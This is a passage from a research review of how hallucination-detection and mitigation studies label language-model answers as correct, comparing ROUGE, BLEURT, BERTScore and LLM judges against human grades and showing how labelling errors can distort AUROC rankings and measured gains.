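| TriviaQA | ROUGE-L above 0.3 | 50.6% | 0.828 | 0.802 |
| TriviaQA | ROUGE-L above 0.5 | 45.6% | 0.835 | 0.810 |
| TriviaQA | Exact match | 39.4% | 0.828 | 0.808 |
| CoQA | ROUGE-L above 0.3 | 82.4% | 0.767 | 0.753 |
| CoQA | ROUGE-L above 0.5 | 76.6% | 0.738 | 0.729 |
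| CoQA | Exact match | 64.6% | 0.675 | 0.673 |

The share of correct answers varies by 11 points on TriviaQA and 18 points on CoQA, but semantic entropy stays ahead in every row. Kuhn and colleagues conclude that their results are relatively insensitive to the rule. That is fair for the order of the two detectors, but the size of the lead is less stable. On CoQA it shrinks from 0.014 to 0.002.

These checks also depended on the kind of answer the models gave. Kuhn and colleagues used OPT, a family of models not trained as chatbots. Their TriviaQA prompts contained ten example questions with answers of a few words, and their CoQA prompts contained reference answers from earlier in the same conversation. The models could therefore copy the style of the references, which is when word overlap works best.

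Later experiments did not always keep these conditions. Du and colleagues, for example, included chat versions of Llama 2 and told them to answer concisely but gave them no examples. We can't judge from a hand check of OPT's short answers how well the same rule labels a chatbot's answers.

A similarity label can influence later experiments through their settings, even if those experiments use a different label. Kuhn and colleagues varied the sampling temperature, which controls how random a model's answers are, and found that semantic entropy had its highest AUROC at a temperature of 0.5. They measured that AUROC with ROUGE-L labels. Du and colleagues later used the same temperature for the detectors in their comparison that need several answers per question.

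### Who used which metric

Two papers list the correctness labels used in earlier uncertainty research. *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (Santilli, Goliński and colleagues, 2025) covers eight papers and gives thresholds. *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods* (Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2025) covers fourteen but doesn't give thresholds.

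Eleven of the fourteen papers in the longer list tested their methods on question answering. Five of these used ROUGE, one of them with BERTScore and another with BLEURT. Another five used an LLM judge, two of them with F1, and one used F1 alone. F1 here is the word-overlap measure that accompanies the reading dataset SQuAD, and it ignores word order. All five papers with a judge are from 2024, while the ROUGE papers run from 2023 to 2025, so judges came into use alongside the older metrics but did not replace them. Neither list is a random sample, so we can't infer from these counts what share of the field used each label.

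The lists differ on some of the papers they share. One is a 2024 paper by Chen and colleagues on EigenScore, a detector that measures how much a model's internal representations vary across several answers. Another is *Improving Uncertainty Estimation through Semantically Diverse Language Generation* (2024), which proposes a way to sample answers that differ in meaning. SentenceBERT, in the third row below, is a learned metric that represents each text as a single vector and compares the two vectors.

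| Paper | Entry in Santilli and colleagues | Entry in Ielanskyi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Kuhn and colleagues | ROUGE-L, threshold 0.5 | ROUGE |
| Farquhar and colleagues | SQuAD F1, threshold 0.3; LLM judge | LLM judge |
| Chen and colleagues | ROUGE-L, threshold 0.5; SentenceBERT, threshold 0.9 | ROUGE |
| *Improving Uncertainty Estimation through Semantically Diverse Language Generation* | ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-L, thresholds from 0.1 to 1.0 | ROUGE; BLEURT |

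Both thresholds that Santilli and colleagues give in the first two rows contradict the original papers. Kuhn and colleagues used 0.3 for their main results and 0.5 only to test robustness, while Farquhar and colleagues used 0.5 for short answers. Santilli and colleagues seem to have swapped the two numbers. Ielanskyi and colleagues correctly list a judge for the main experiments of Farquhar and colleagues, but they leave out the F1 rule for short answers. Their entry in the last row is probably the more complete one, because the same four people wrote both papers.

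Such slips matter to anyone who tries to reproduce an experiment. Kuhn and colleagues used 8,000 TriviaQA questions. Raising the threshold from 0.3 to 0.5 would relabel about 400 of the answers from correct to wrong and lower the model's measured accuracy by five percentage points.

An entry that just says "ROUGE" doesn't specify the variant, which can make a larger difference. Ielanskyi and colleagues found that a widely used implementation of ROUGE-2, which compares word pairs, returns zero when either text has fewer than two words, so the answer "Paris" scores 0 against the reference "Paris". For BLEU, the minimum is four words. Most reference answers in the datasets they examined have only one or two words, so a paper that used either metric could reject large numbers of perfect answers.

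### What a TruthfulQA score can mean in mitigation research

Mitigation papers also use TruthfulQA, but "truthfulness" on that benchmark can refer to several measurements. Lin and colleagues provide human grades, the difference rule, and two automatic scores.

GPT-judge is a version of GPT-3 trained to classify answers to TruthfulQA questions as true or false. Its training data consisted of about 6,900 reference answers and 15,500 hand-graded model answers. The data covered every question in TruthfulQA because the classifier only has to work on that dataset. GPT-judge classifies a model's answer without measuring its similarity to a reference.

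The other score comes from a multiple-choice version of the test, in which the model doesn't write anything. Researchers calculate how likely the model is to produce each of the stored references, and the score is the true references' share of the total:

Multiple-choice score = likelihood of all true references / likelihood of all true and false references

Suppose a model assigns likelihoods of 0.03 and 0.01 to two true references, and 0.05 and 0.01 to two false ones. Its multiple-choice score is 0.04/0.10, or 0.4. This score avoids similarity metrics, but a higher score only shows that the model has shifted probability towards the listed true answers, and it could still give a false answer when a user asks the question.

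Cost influenced which of these measurements researchers reported. After the dataset came out, other groups tested several newer models on it, including InstructGPT, which OpenAI trained on human preferences, and WebGPT, which can search the web. Human judges graded written answers from the largest model in each family. To show the trend across model sizes, the groups reported more detailed multiple-choice results because these are cheap to produce.

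Even a human-graded score depends on what the graders count. Lin and colleagues tested a simple mitigation method, a prompt that encouraged GPT-3 to be truthful. The share of truthful answers rose from 20.4% to 58.1%, but the share of answers that were both truthful and informative rose only from 18.2% to 21.4%. Most of the gain came from answers that avoided falsehoods by saying little. Reporting only the first figure would make the prompt look far more useful than it was.

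### Why researchers kept using similarity labels

Similarity scores appeal to researchers largely because there are so many answers to label. *HaloScope*'s four datasets contain about 22,500 questions, and Du and colleagues reserve a quarter of them for testing, which leaves about 5,600 answers to label for each model. ROUGE can label them all in moments on an ordinary computer. Kuhn and colleagues write that human evaluation, proprietary models and expensive training had put this kind of research out of reach for many academic groups. They wanted a method others could run with free, open-source tools.

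Similarity metrics also give the same score every time if the software and settings stay the same. Lin and colleagues describe human evaluation as difficult to replicate, and an LLM judge can give a different label when researchers run it again. Lin and colleagues trained GPT-judge through OpenAI's paid service, so other groups can rebuild it only while the company offers the underlying model.

Researchers also want to compare new results with old ones. Du and colleagues describe their evaluation as consistent with previous studies. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that simple overlap rules have limitations, but defend using one for short answers, arguing that it is common practice and that its errors are fairly small on the usual datasets. This argument is reasonable for short answers, but weaker when a paper follows common practice without checking that its own answers are short.

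Cost is a much weaker reason to use similarity scores now that LLM judges are cheap. Ielanskyi and colleagues estimate that all the judge labels for their experiments, from several judges, cost about $40. Generating the answers and calculating the uncertainty scores took around 600 hours of GPU time. Human grading is still expensive, but researchers who can't afford it can use LLM judges instead of ROUGE.

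### Practice in 2026

Some researchers who relied on similarity labels have since changed their method. *Harnessing Reasoning Trajectories for Hallucination Detection via Answer-agreement Representation Shaping* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) presents a detector for models that write out their reasoning before answering. Its corresponding author, Sean Du, appears to be the Xuefeng Du who led *HaloScope*. Like *HaloScope*, the paper tests on TruthfulQA and TriviaQA, but it takes its correctness labels from the language model Qwen3-32B instead of BLEURT. Using a language model as the judge also suits the paper's two other datasets, which contain mathematics problems, where a single digit can decide whether an answer is right.

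The new detector can still use a similarity metric in training, which involves slightly disturbing the model's internal state and checking whether the final answer stays the same. According to the paper, either a similarity metric or a language model could do this check, and the main experiments use a language model.

This change makes older tables harder to use. *HaloScope* reported an AUROC of 78.64% for its detector on TruthfulQA with a chat version of Llama 2, using BLEURT labels. The 2026 paper reports 57.78% for the same detector on the same dataset with Qwen3-8B, using labels from the judge. The model, the style of answer and the label all changed, so we can't tell from the 21-point drop how much of the earlier result was due to BLEURT. The 2026 paper reruns the older detectors on its own test data, so every method has the same labels. But it keeps the default settings from the detectors'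 original papers, and some of those settings were chosen using similarity labels.

One paper can't show how common the switch to judges is. The switch was also gradual, since *Shaking to Reveal* reported results with a judge, BLEURT and ROUGE-L side by side in 2025. Even when new papers use judges, the rankings published in older papers still depend on similarity labels unless someone relabels the answers.

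## How well do the metrics agree with human annotators?

The rankings in those older papers are only as reliable as the labels behind them, and the most direct way to test a label is to have people judge the same answers. Four studies report such tests, or something close. They used different questions and labellers, so their results can't be compared directly.

| Study | Answers tested | Who supplied the labels | What a favorable label means |
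|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | About 15,500 answers to TruthfulQA questions from 19 combinations of model and prompt, plus 250 answers from a person | The researchers | The answer asserts nothing false |
| *The Illusion of Progress* | 200 answers from Mistral to NQ-Open questions | Three volunteers per answer | The answer is correct |
| Santilli and colleagues | 450 answers from Qwen2.5-7B to questions from three datasets | Four paid annotators per answer | The answer means the same as the reference |
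| Kulkarni and colleagues | Existing dialogue responses and question-answering data | Human annotators for some of the data, the way the dataset was built for the rest | The response is supported, or is not a deliberate falsehood |

### TruthfulQA and the rule that calls everything false

Lin and colleagues graded their models' answers by hand, then checked how often their difference rule matched those grades. Under this rule, an answer counts as true if it is closer to a true reference than to any false one. They tried the rule with ROUGE-1 and with BLEURT.

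Agreement rates like these need a baseline. If 80% of a model's answers are false, labeling every answer false will match the graders 80% of the time. The table below shows this baseline next to the two metrics and GPT-judge, a classifier the researchers trained. Each figure is the percentage of answers on which the method matched the human graders. UnifiedQA is an older model built for question answering.

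| Source of the answers | Calling every answer false | ROUGE-1 | BLEURT | GPT-judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest GPT-3 | 63.2 | 65.7 | 64.3 | 90.2 |
| Largest GPT-3 | 79.6 | 89.0 | 90.8 | 96.2 |
| Largest GPT-3, prompt encouraging truth | 41.9 | 91.9 | 94.1 | 95.1 |
| Largest GPT-3, prompt encouraging falsehood | 87.5 | 84.8 | 82.3 | 93.6 |
| Smallest UnifiedQA | 42.0 | 54.8 | 58.0 | 86.8 |
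| Average of all 19 combinations | 61.7 | 72.1 | 73.7 | 89.9 |
| A person with internet access | 6 | 71.7 | 72.1 | 89.5 |

BLEURT agreed with the graders on 58% to 94% of answers, depending on the model and prompt. It beat the baseline by 12 points on average, but by only about one point for the smallest GPT-3, and it did worse than the baseline with the prompt that encouraged falsehood. It did best with the prompt that encouraged truth. More than a third of the answers to that prompt were uninformative, and a stock reply such as "I have no comment" may be easier to match than an explanation.

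The human-written answers in the last row need the opposite baseline, calling every answer true, because the graders judged 94% of them true. That baseline would have beaten BLEURT by about 22 points and GPT-judge by more than four. BLEURT mislabelled 28% of these answers although only 6% were false, so most of its errors must have been true answers that it labelled false.

Lin and colleagues also tested whether a better measure of similarity would help. They trained a version of GPT-3 to predict whether two answers mean the same thing, and used it in place of BLEURT in the difference rule. Average agreement was 72.6%, slightly below BLEURT's. GPT-judge, which started from a GPT-3 model of the same size, reached 89.9%, so model size can't explain the gap. GPT-judge was trained to predict truth instead of similarity, which probably explains much of it. But its training data also covered every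 question in the test, which gave it an advantage.

The human grades are not perfect either. An outside checker saw one true and one false reference answer for each of 100 questions and disagreed with the researchers about which was true on seven. The researchers suspect that the checker was wrong on some of these. Even if the researchers were wrong on all seven, a 7% error rate would be too low to explain the 26% of answers on which BLEURT and the graders disagreed.

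### ROUGE mostly errs by rejecting correct answers

*The Illusion of Progress* uses 200 answers from Mistral, a small chat model, to questions from NQ-Open. Friends and acquaintances of the researchers annotated the answers, and refusals counted as incorrect. The table compares ROUGE-L and an LLM judge, GPT-4o mini, with the annotators' consensus. Precision and recall are for the "hallucinated" class.

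| Label | Precision | Recall | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-L, threshold 0.3 | 0.401 | 0.957 | 0.142 |
| LLM judge | 0.736 | 0.957 | 0.723 |

The paper doesn't name the statistic in the last column or report the counts behind the table. But all the figures fit a sample of 130 correct and 70 wrong answers, with Cohen's kappa as the measure of agreement. The counts would then be as follows.

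| Label | Correct answers accepted (of 130) | Wrong answers accepted (of 70) | True-acceptance rate | False-acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-L, threshold 0.3 | 30 | 3 | 23% | 4% |
| LLM judge | 106 | 3 | 82% | 4% |

ROUGE and the judge were equally good at catching wrong answers, but ROUGE rejected 100 correct answers and the judge rejected 24. Errors like accepting "23 episodes" for "24 episodes" were therefore rare in this sample, while rejections of correct answers were very common. In a typical case from the paper, a model was asked when *Pride and Prejudice* was written and replied with a full sentence that named Jane Austen and gave the year 1813. The reference was just "1813", so the extra words lowered the score below the threshold.

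*The Illusion of Progress* is inconsistent about ROUGE's precision. Its abstract says that ROUGE has "extremely low precision", which matches the table, but a later paragraph refers to "its high precision" and says that it misses many critical errors. An earlier version made the same mistake in its main summary of the human study, and the published version corrected only that sentence. The discussion also says that metrics like ROUGE "consistently reward fluent yet factually incorrect responses", but in the human study ROUGE did this for only about three of the 70 wrong answers.

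The sample also exaggerates how often ROUGE is wrong. The researchers picked answers on which ROUGE and the judge disagreed, to study how ROUGE fails. Because there are only two classes, either ROUGE or the judge must be wrong each time they disagree. Both will therefore usually agree with human annotators less often on such a sample than on a random one. Some of the answers were not disagreements, although an appendix suggests that all of them were. ROUGE flagged 167 of the 200 answers and the judge flagged 91, so at least 58 must have been flagged by both.

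We can therefore conclude that the judge agreed with the annotators more than ROUGE did, but not that ROUGE has a kappa of 0.142 on NQ-Open or rejects 77% of Mistral's correct answers there.

### What the full data adds

The same paper reports how many answers ROUGE and the judge accepted across all 11,602 questions in its three datasets, and these totals don't depend on the selected sample. If we take the judge's labels as the standard, the totals limit how high ROUGE's true-acceptance rate could be. With no examples in the prompt, ROUGE accepted 7.8% of Mistral's answers to NQ-Open and the judge accepted 39.0%. ROUGE therefore accepted at most 20% (7.8/39.0) of the answers the judge considered correct, and fewer if the judge rejected any that ROUGE accepted.

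The next table gives this upper limit for each combination. The real rates are lower wherever ROUGE also accepted answers that the judge rejected.

| Model | Dataset | Limit without examples in the prompt | Limit with five examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | NQ-Open | 56% | 96% |
| Llama | SQuAD | 81% | 100% |
| Llama | TriviaQA | 83% | 92% |
| Mistral | NQ-Open | 20% | 58% |
| Mistral | SQuAD | 23% | 71% |
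| Mistral | TriviaQA | 45% | 77% |

So the way the researchers chose the sample does not fully explain the low true-acceptance rate in the human study. When Mistral answered NQ-Open questions without examples, ROUGE rejected most of its correct answers, unless the judge was badly wrong about them. The problem was much smaller for Llama on TriviaQA, so the same metric with the same threshold can be tolerable for one model and close to useless for another.

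Both prompts included an instruction to answer as briefly as possible, but the models often didn't follow it. The examples, with answers like "Paris" and "100", seem to have worked better.

ROUGE accepted 22.0% of Llama's answers on SQuAD and the judge accepted only 18.3%, so at least 3.7% of the answers passed ROUGE but failed the judge. The 100% entry for Llama on SQuAD is therefore not evidence of accuracy. False acceptances do occur, although they were rare in the human study.

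*The Illusion of Progress* also tested other metrics against the judge on this data. It used AUROC, which needs no threshold, to measure how well each metric's scores separate correct answers from wrong ones. SummaC and UniEval, the last two metrics in the table, use trained networks to estimate whether one text is factually consistent with another. The figures are averages over the three datasets.

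| Metric | Llama, no examples | Llama, five examples | Mistral, no examples | Mistral, five examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE | 0.878 | 0.921 | 0.825 | 0.878 |
| BLEU | 0.624 | 0.536 | 0.682 | 0.627 |
| BERTScore | 0.769 | 0.848 | 0.730 | 0.770 |
| SummaC | 0.782 | 0.776 | 0.778 | 0.795 |
| UniEval | 0.830 | 0.933 | 0.706 | 0.801 |

ROUGE beat BERTScore in every column, by 0.07 to 0.11. It also beat every other metric, except UniEval on Llama's answers with examples. Its lead over BERTScore is surprising, since Zhang and colleagues designed BERTScore to fix the weaknesses of word counting. This may be because most of the references are names, dates and numbers. These rarely need paraphrasing, and a wrong name can have a vector very similar to that of the right one.

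ROUGE's lead may also be inflated. The judge sees the reference answer, so if shared words influence its verdicts, they will tend to agree with ROUGE. Wrong answers in this data also tended to be longer than correct ones, and ROUGE gives long answers low scores regardless of their content.

BLEU did badly partly because it requires a minimum length. Without examples, the judge rejected an average of 57.0% of Mistral's answers, and BLEU flagged hallucinations with a precision of 0.573 and a recall of 0.996. Flagging every answer would give roughly the same figures. BERTScore labeled the same answers only slightly better, with a precision of 0.586 and a recall of 0.990.

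### The threshold does much of the damage

ROUGE scores separated Mistral's correct answers from its incorrect ones fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.825. Converting the scores to labels with a threshold of 0.3 lost most of that information, and the labels rejected most of the correct answers to NQ-Open and SQuAD.

To compare metrics with human judgments, Santilli and colleagues asked Qwen2.5-7B, a small chat model, 150 questions each from TriviaQA, NQ-Open and SimpleQA (a set of short factual questions), and told it to reply in "a single brief but complete sentence". Annotators saw each question, its reference answer and the model's answer, and decided whether the two answers meant the same thing. They had to ignore their own knowledge and could not look anything up. If a reference was wrong, an answer that repeated the mistake counted as correct. The study therefore tests how well a metric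 recognizes equivalent answers, which is slightly easier than recognizing true ones.

The researchers calculated Cohen's kappa between the annotators and each metric. An LLM judge and AlignScore agreed most closely with the annotators. AlignScore is a fairly small network trained on several tasks, including fact verification and paraphrase detection, to estimate whether one text supports another. ROUGE-L recall with a threshold of 1 came next. Most of the other lexical-overlap and learned metrics agreed poorly with the annotators, and some showed no agreement beyond chance.

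An informative metric can still have a kappa near zero. If the threshold is so high that nearly every answer fails, the labels are almost all the same and can't agree with the annotators beyond chance, even if the underlying scores rank the answers sensibly. Santilli and colleagues tried thresholds of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5 for the F1 version of ROUGE-L, and 0.4 and 0.9 for SentenceBERT. Agreement with the annotators changed a great deal for both metrics.

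No single threshold solves this, because the best value differed between datasets and depended on how wordy the answers were. Finding it also requires human labels, which the metric was supposed to replace. The researchers set BERTScore's threshold at 0.8 because that value agreed best with their annotators. BERTScore still did worse than ROUGE-L recall, even with this advantage, which it wouldn't have in a study without human labels.

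Recall did better than F1 because the answers were full sentences and most references were short. With a threshold of 1, recall accepts an answer only if it contains every word of the reference in the same order, and it ignores all other words. The next table compares recall and F1 on the *Pride and Prejudice* answer, a full-sentence version of the false *Grey's Anatomy* answer, and an answer about what a topographic map shows. The first and third come from *The Illusion of Progress*.

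| Answer | Reference | True? | ROUGE-L F1 | ROUGE-L recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Pride and Prejudice was written by Jane Austen and published in 1813" | "1813" | Yes | 0.15 | 1 |
| "There were 23 episodes in season 14 of Grey's Anatomy" | "24 episodes" | No | 0.17 | 0.5 |
| "Elevation" | "Relief" | Yes | 0 | 0 |

F1 scores the false answer in the second row higher than the true one in the first, so no threshold can label both correctly. Recall with a threshold of 1 labels both correctly but mislabels the third answer, as any metric that only counts words must. Recall also marks an answer that lists several possibilities as correct if the right one is among them, so Santilli and colleagues still prefer an LLM judge.

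Kuhn and colleagues favored ROUGE-L F1 in their hand check, but their models answered in a few words rather than complete sentences, so their finding doesn't contradict these results.

### Agreement scores that can't be compared

Kulkarni and colleagues compared six ways of detecting hallucinations on five datasets. Three are from Begin, a collection of dialogues in which a model must base its responses on a supplied text. Human annotators had already marked these responses as faithful or unfaithful. The other two are from HaluEval, where ChatGPT wrote the hallucinated answers on purpose, so the labels come from how the dataset was made rather than from a person judging each answer.

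The six methods included only one similarity metric in the usual sense, a version of BERTScore called K-BERTScore that compares a response with the supplied text instead of a reference answer. The others were:

- UniEval's consistency score
- Q², which generates questions from the response and checks whether the supplied text gives the same answers
- Critic, a classifier trained on dialogue to spot unfaithful responses
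- an LLM judge, which the paper calls GPT-4 although the model was the smaller GPT-4o mini
- an ensemble that combines the other five

The study used ROUGE-L, SacreBLEU and ordinary BERTScore elsewhere but didn't test them against these labels. Its agreement figures are therefore better evidence about faithfulness than about whether similarity to a reference answer can serve as a proxy for factual correctness.

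The paper's main table also mixes two measures of agreement. For the judge and Critic, which give yes-or-no verdicts, it reports weighted F1, the average of the F1 scores for each class, weighted by class size. For the other four methods, it reports the area under the precision-recall curve (PRAUC), which summarizes precision and recall over all possible thresholds. A PRAUC of 0.68 therefore can't be ranked against a weighted F1 of 0.67. An appendix gives weighted F1 for all six methods, which allows a fairer comparison.

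| Method | Average in the main table | Measure used there | Average weighted F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLM judge | 0.74 | Weighted F1 | 0.74 |
| Ensemble | 0.72 | PRAUC | 0.73 |
| Q² | 0.68 | PRAUC | 0.57 |
| Critic | 0.67 | Weighted F1 | 0.67 |
| K-BERTScore | 0.65 | PRAUC | 0.66 |
| UniEval consistency | 0.50 | PRAUC | 0.54 |

Q² seems slightly ahead of Critic in the main table but is ten points behind it when both are scored with the same measure. Part of this drop comes from the threshold that weighted F1 requires. On one Begin dataset, Q² got a weighted F1 of 0.40, while labeling every response as hallucinated would have scored 0.75.

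That figure of 0.75 also shows that weighted F1 can be misleading when most responses belong to one class. About 83% of the responses in that dataset were unfaithful, and K-BERTScore got 0.75 by labelling all but three of the 2,950 responses as hallucinated. Over the three Begin datasets, it labelled all but five of more than 10,000 responses as hallucinated, so its labels there were nearly worthless. On another Begin dataset, the LLM judge scored 0.71, while labelling every response as hallucinated would have scored 0.74, even though the judge did separate faithful from unfaithful responses to some extent. Kappa would have been a better choice, because a constant label gets a kappa of zero.

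On HaluEval's question-answering data, K-BERTScore separated true from hallucinated answers with a weighted F1 of 0.76, compared with 0.66 for the judge and 0.87 for Q². These results may not carry over to mistakes models make naturally, because HaluEval's hallucinated answers were written deliberately, and such answers can differ from true ones in style as well as content. *The Illusion of Progress* found that the hallucinated answers in HaluEval tended to be longer.

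Kulkarni and colleagues also compared the methods with each other using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if two methods rank the responses identically, about 0 if the rankings are unrelated, and negative if they tend to be reversed. Most correlations were weak, and on Begin, UniEval's consistency score had a moderate negative correlation with the judge. Two nearly unrelated scores can't both be good measures of the same thing, so papers that report fewer hallucinations under different metrics may be describing different changes.

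Agreement between metrics doesn't by itself show that they detect hallucinations well. On two of the Begin datasets, UniEval and K-BERTScore were correct on the same responses more than 80% of the time. They overlapped so much because both labeled nearly every response as hallucinated, and most of the responses were.

### Do learned metrics beat word counting?

The evidence is mixed on whether learned metrics agree with human annotators better than ROUGE does, and the answer seems to depend on the kind of reference and the learned metric. On TruthfulQA, BLEURT agreed with human graders more often than ROUGE-1 for 15 of 19 combinations of model and prompt, but its average lead was only 1.7 points. On short factual questions, ROUGE beat BERTScore in *The Illusion of Progress*, and ROUGE-L recall beat both BERTScore and SentenceBERT in the study by Santilli and colleagues.

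TruthfulQA has references written as full sentences, where different wording is common, so a metric that recognizes paraphrases is more useful there than on the short factual datasets, which mostly ask for a name or a number. This would explain the pattern, but the studies also used different learned metrics and different rules, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of the dataset. None of the four studies checks the rule from *HaloScope*, which requires a BLEURT score above 0.5 against correct references only. The TruthfulQA figures can't be used to support that rule, because they come from one that also uses false references.

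AlignScore is the strongest evidence in favor of learned metrics. Santilli and colleagues group it with LLM judges, but it is a trained network that scores an answer against a reference, much as BLEURT does. It agreed with annotators about as well as the prompted judge did and was much less sensitive to the threshold than ROUGE-L F1 or BERTScore. Its training task may matter more than its use of a neural network. BLEURT was trained to imitate ratings of translations, and BERTScore's network was trained mainly to fill gaps in text, while AlignScore was trained to predict whether one text supports another. GPT-judge's lead over the GPT-3 model trained to recognize similar answers fits this explanation.

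In all three studies that compared similarity metrics with a language model trained or prompted to judge answers, the language model agreed more closely with the human labels. On TruthfulQA alone, its lead ranged from one point to more than thirty, depending on the source of the answers. An agreement figure from another study therefore supports a paper's labels only if the paper uses the same metric on similar answers. For Mistral on NQ-Open, changing only the prompt, by adding five short examples, raised the limit on ROUGE's true-acceptance rate from 20% to 58%.

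## When does a labelling error change a comparison, and when does it only add noise?

A metric can mislabel many answers and still rank two methods correctly if its errors affect both equally. Errors that favor one method can reverse the ranking. For mitigation methods, this depends on whether the metric's acceptance rates stay the same when the model's answers change. For detectors, it depends on whether the metric's errors are related to the detector's scores.

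### A real gain that looks like a loss

Suppose that a share p of a model's answers is correct. A metric accepts some of these and some of the wrong answers, so the share of correct answers that a paper reports is:

Measured share = (true-acceptance rate × p) + (false-acceptance rate × (1 − p))

If both rates are the same with and without a mitigation method, the difference between the two measured shares is:

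Measured gain = (true-acceptance rate − false-acceptance rate) × true gain

If the metric's error rates are the same for both systems, labelling errors shrink the measured gain but can't reverse it, as long as the metric accepts correct answers more often than wrong ones. If it accepts 95% of correct answers and 5% of wrong ones, a true gain of ten points appears as nine. At 75% and 15%, the same gain appears as six, and researchers would need about 2.8 times as many questions as with perfect labels to distinguish it from chance.

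This reassurance does not hold if the method changes the rates. In the invented example below, a mitigation method makes a model more accurate but wordier. The middle row shows the result the metric would give if the rates stayed the same.

| System | True share correct | True-acceptance rate | False-acceptance rate | Measured share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 50% | 0.95 | 0.05 | 50.0% |
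| Mitigated model, same rates | 60% | 0.95 | 0.05 | 59.0% |
| Mitigated model, wordier answers | 60% | 0.70 | 0.03 | 43.2% |

The extra words lower the scores of correct and wrong answers alike, so the true-acceptance and false-acceptance rates both fall. Out of every 100 answers from the wordier model, 60 are correct, and the metric rejects 18 of those. A real gain of ten points then looks like a loss of 6.8 points. If the false-acceptance rate is 0.03, any true-acceptance rate below about 0.81 turns this gain into an apparent loss.

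A significance test does not protect against this. With 1,000 questions, a standard test on the measured shares would give a p-value of about 0.002, so the false loss would look well established. Adding questions would lower the p-value further, because a larger sample reduces chance variation but not the bias.

The rates also change in real experiments. When *The Illusion of Progress* added five short examples to the prompt, Mistral's measured accuracy on NQ-Open rose by 13 points under ROUGE but fell by about three points under the LLM judge, so ROUGE probably accepted a much larger share of the correct answers than before. The change in style made the method look better here, whereas it made the method look worse in the invented example.

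Researchers who know both rates can solve the formula for p, but they need to measure the rates separately for each method they compare.

### Random errors pull every detector towards 0.5

In detection studies, labelling errors change a detector's AUROC. Ielanskyi and colleagues work out by how much if each label flips at random with probability q:

AUROC with random errors = AUROC × (1 − 2q) + q

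With 10% of labels flipped, an AUROC of 0.80 becomes 0.74 and an AUROC of 0.70 becomes 0.66. Every detector's score moves towards 0.5, the score for guessing, by the same proportion, so their order doesn't change, although chance can reorder detectors with similar scores in a small test set.

The derivation assumes equal numbers of correct and wrong answers, which real datasets rarely have. Suppose 80 of 100 answers are correct, and the metric mislabels 10% of the correct answers and 10% of the wrong ones. It then rejects 18 wrong answers and eight correct ones, so almost a third of the "hallucinated" labels are mistaken.

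Santilli and colleagues give a formula that works for any mix. Let a be the share of accepted answers that are correct, and b the share of rejected answers that are wrong. Their formula then simplifies to:

Measured AUROC = 0.5 + (AUROC − 0.5) × (a + b − 1)

If there are equal numbers of correct and wrong answers and 10% of the labels are flipped, a and b are both 0.9, and the formula again turns 0.80 into 0.74. With 80 correct and 20 wrong answers at the same flip rate, a is 0.97 and b is 0.69, so 0.80 becomes 0.70. Outside hallucination research, *On Symmetric Losses for Learning from Corrupted Labels* (2019) derives the same linear relationship for classifiers.

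This formula also holds when a metric makes more errors on correct answers than on wrong ones, so ROUGE's tendency to reject correct answers would not by itself change the order of detectors. The order stays the same if a and b add up to more than 1, which means the labels are better than chance, and if the errors are unrelated to the detectors' scores. ROUGE's errors are often related to those scores.

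### How a shared bias rewards the wrong detector

Santilli and colleagues start their argument from the definition of AUROC. When a metric supplies the labels, each comparison pairs an answer the metric accepted with one it rejected, and the detector succeeds if it gives the rejected answer a higher hallucination score. Either label can be wrong, so there are four kinds of pair.

| Accepted answer | Rejected answer | Detector's chance of success if errors are random |
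|---|---|---|
| Correct | Wrong | True AUROC |
| Correct | Correct | 0.5 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 0.5 |
| Wrong | Correct | 1 − true AUROC |

The measured AUROC is an average of the last column, weighted by how common each pair is. These weights depend only on the metric, so random errors affect all detectors in the same way.

The last column no longer holds if the metric and the detector both respond to the same feature of an answer. Suppose a metric tends to reject long answers and a detector's scores rise with length. When both answers in a pair are correct, the rejected one is usually longer, so more than half the time the detector gives it the higher score and is credited with finding a hallucination, although neither answer is one.

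An invented example shows how large the effect can be. A model gives 50 correct and 50 wrong answers, and half of each group are long. One detector measures only length, so its true AUROC is 0.5. The other ignores length and has a true AUROC of 0.70. Two metrics each label 25 of the 50 correct answers as correct and every other answer as wrong. The 25 are a random selection under one metric and the short answers under the other.

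| Detector | True AUROC | AUROC if the metric rejects correct answers at random | AUROC if the metric rejects long correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length only | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.83 |
| Ignores length | 0.70 | 0.63 | 0.63 |

The useless detector scores highest in the last column. All 25 accepted answers are short, and 50 of the 75 rejected answers are long, so it ranks those 50 above every accepted answer and ties the other 25 with them. Counting each tie as half a success gives 62.5/75, or 0.83.

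The two metrics have the same true-acceptance rate, false-acceptance rate and kappa, so researchers cannot use these figures to determine whether a metric's errors change a comparison of detectors. They have to check which answers the metric gets wrong.

Santilli and colleagues state in their abstract that any shared bias skews AUROC rankings. Their proof supports the slightly weaker claim that a shared bias shifts each detector's AUROC by an amount that depends on the detector. The ranking may stay the same if the detectors' AUROCs are far apart or the detectors share the bias to a similar degree. A shared bias can also lower a detector's AUROC. If a detector gives long answers lower hallucination scores, a metric that rejects long answers will make the detector look worse than it is.

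Ielanskyi and colleagues also derive a formula for errors that depend on the answer. They conclude that the damage grows with the share of mislabelled answers and with the difference in how well a detector ranks mislabelled and correctly labelled ones. But their formula still uses 0.5 for pairs in which the metric has mislabelled only one answer. In the example above, the length detector succeeds on every pair of correct answers in which the metric accepted one and rejected the other, so the formula would understate the effect.

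Santilli and colleagues suggest that rare words could cause the same problem as length. An unusual word can make a model less certain and is also less likely to appear in the reference answer, so a lexical-overlap metric may reject a correct answer that an uncertainty-based detector also flags.

Labelling errors can change a comparison more directly when a detector is trained on the labels. Some detectors are probes, small classifiers trained to predict correctness from a model's internal state. A probe trained on a metric's labels can learn to predict the metric's errors along with real hallucinations, and a test that uses labels from the same metric would count both as correct predictions. Santilli and colleagues trained probes on labels from ROUGE-L recall and from an LLM judge, and report that the probes' relative performance varied dramatically with the metric used for testing.

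### Detectors that respond to length

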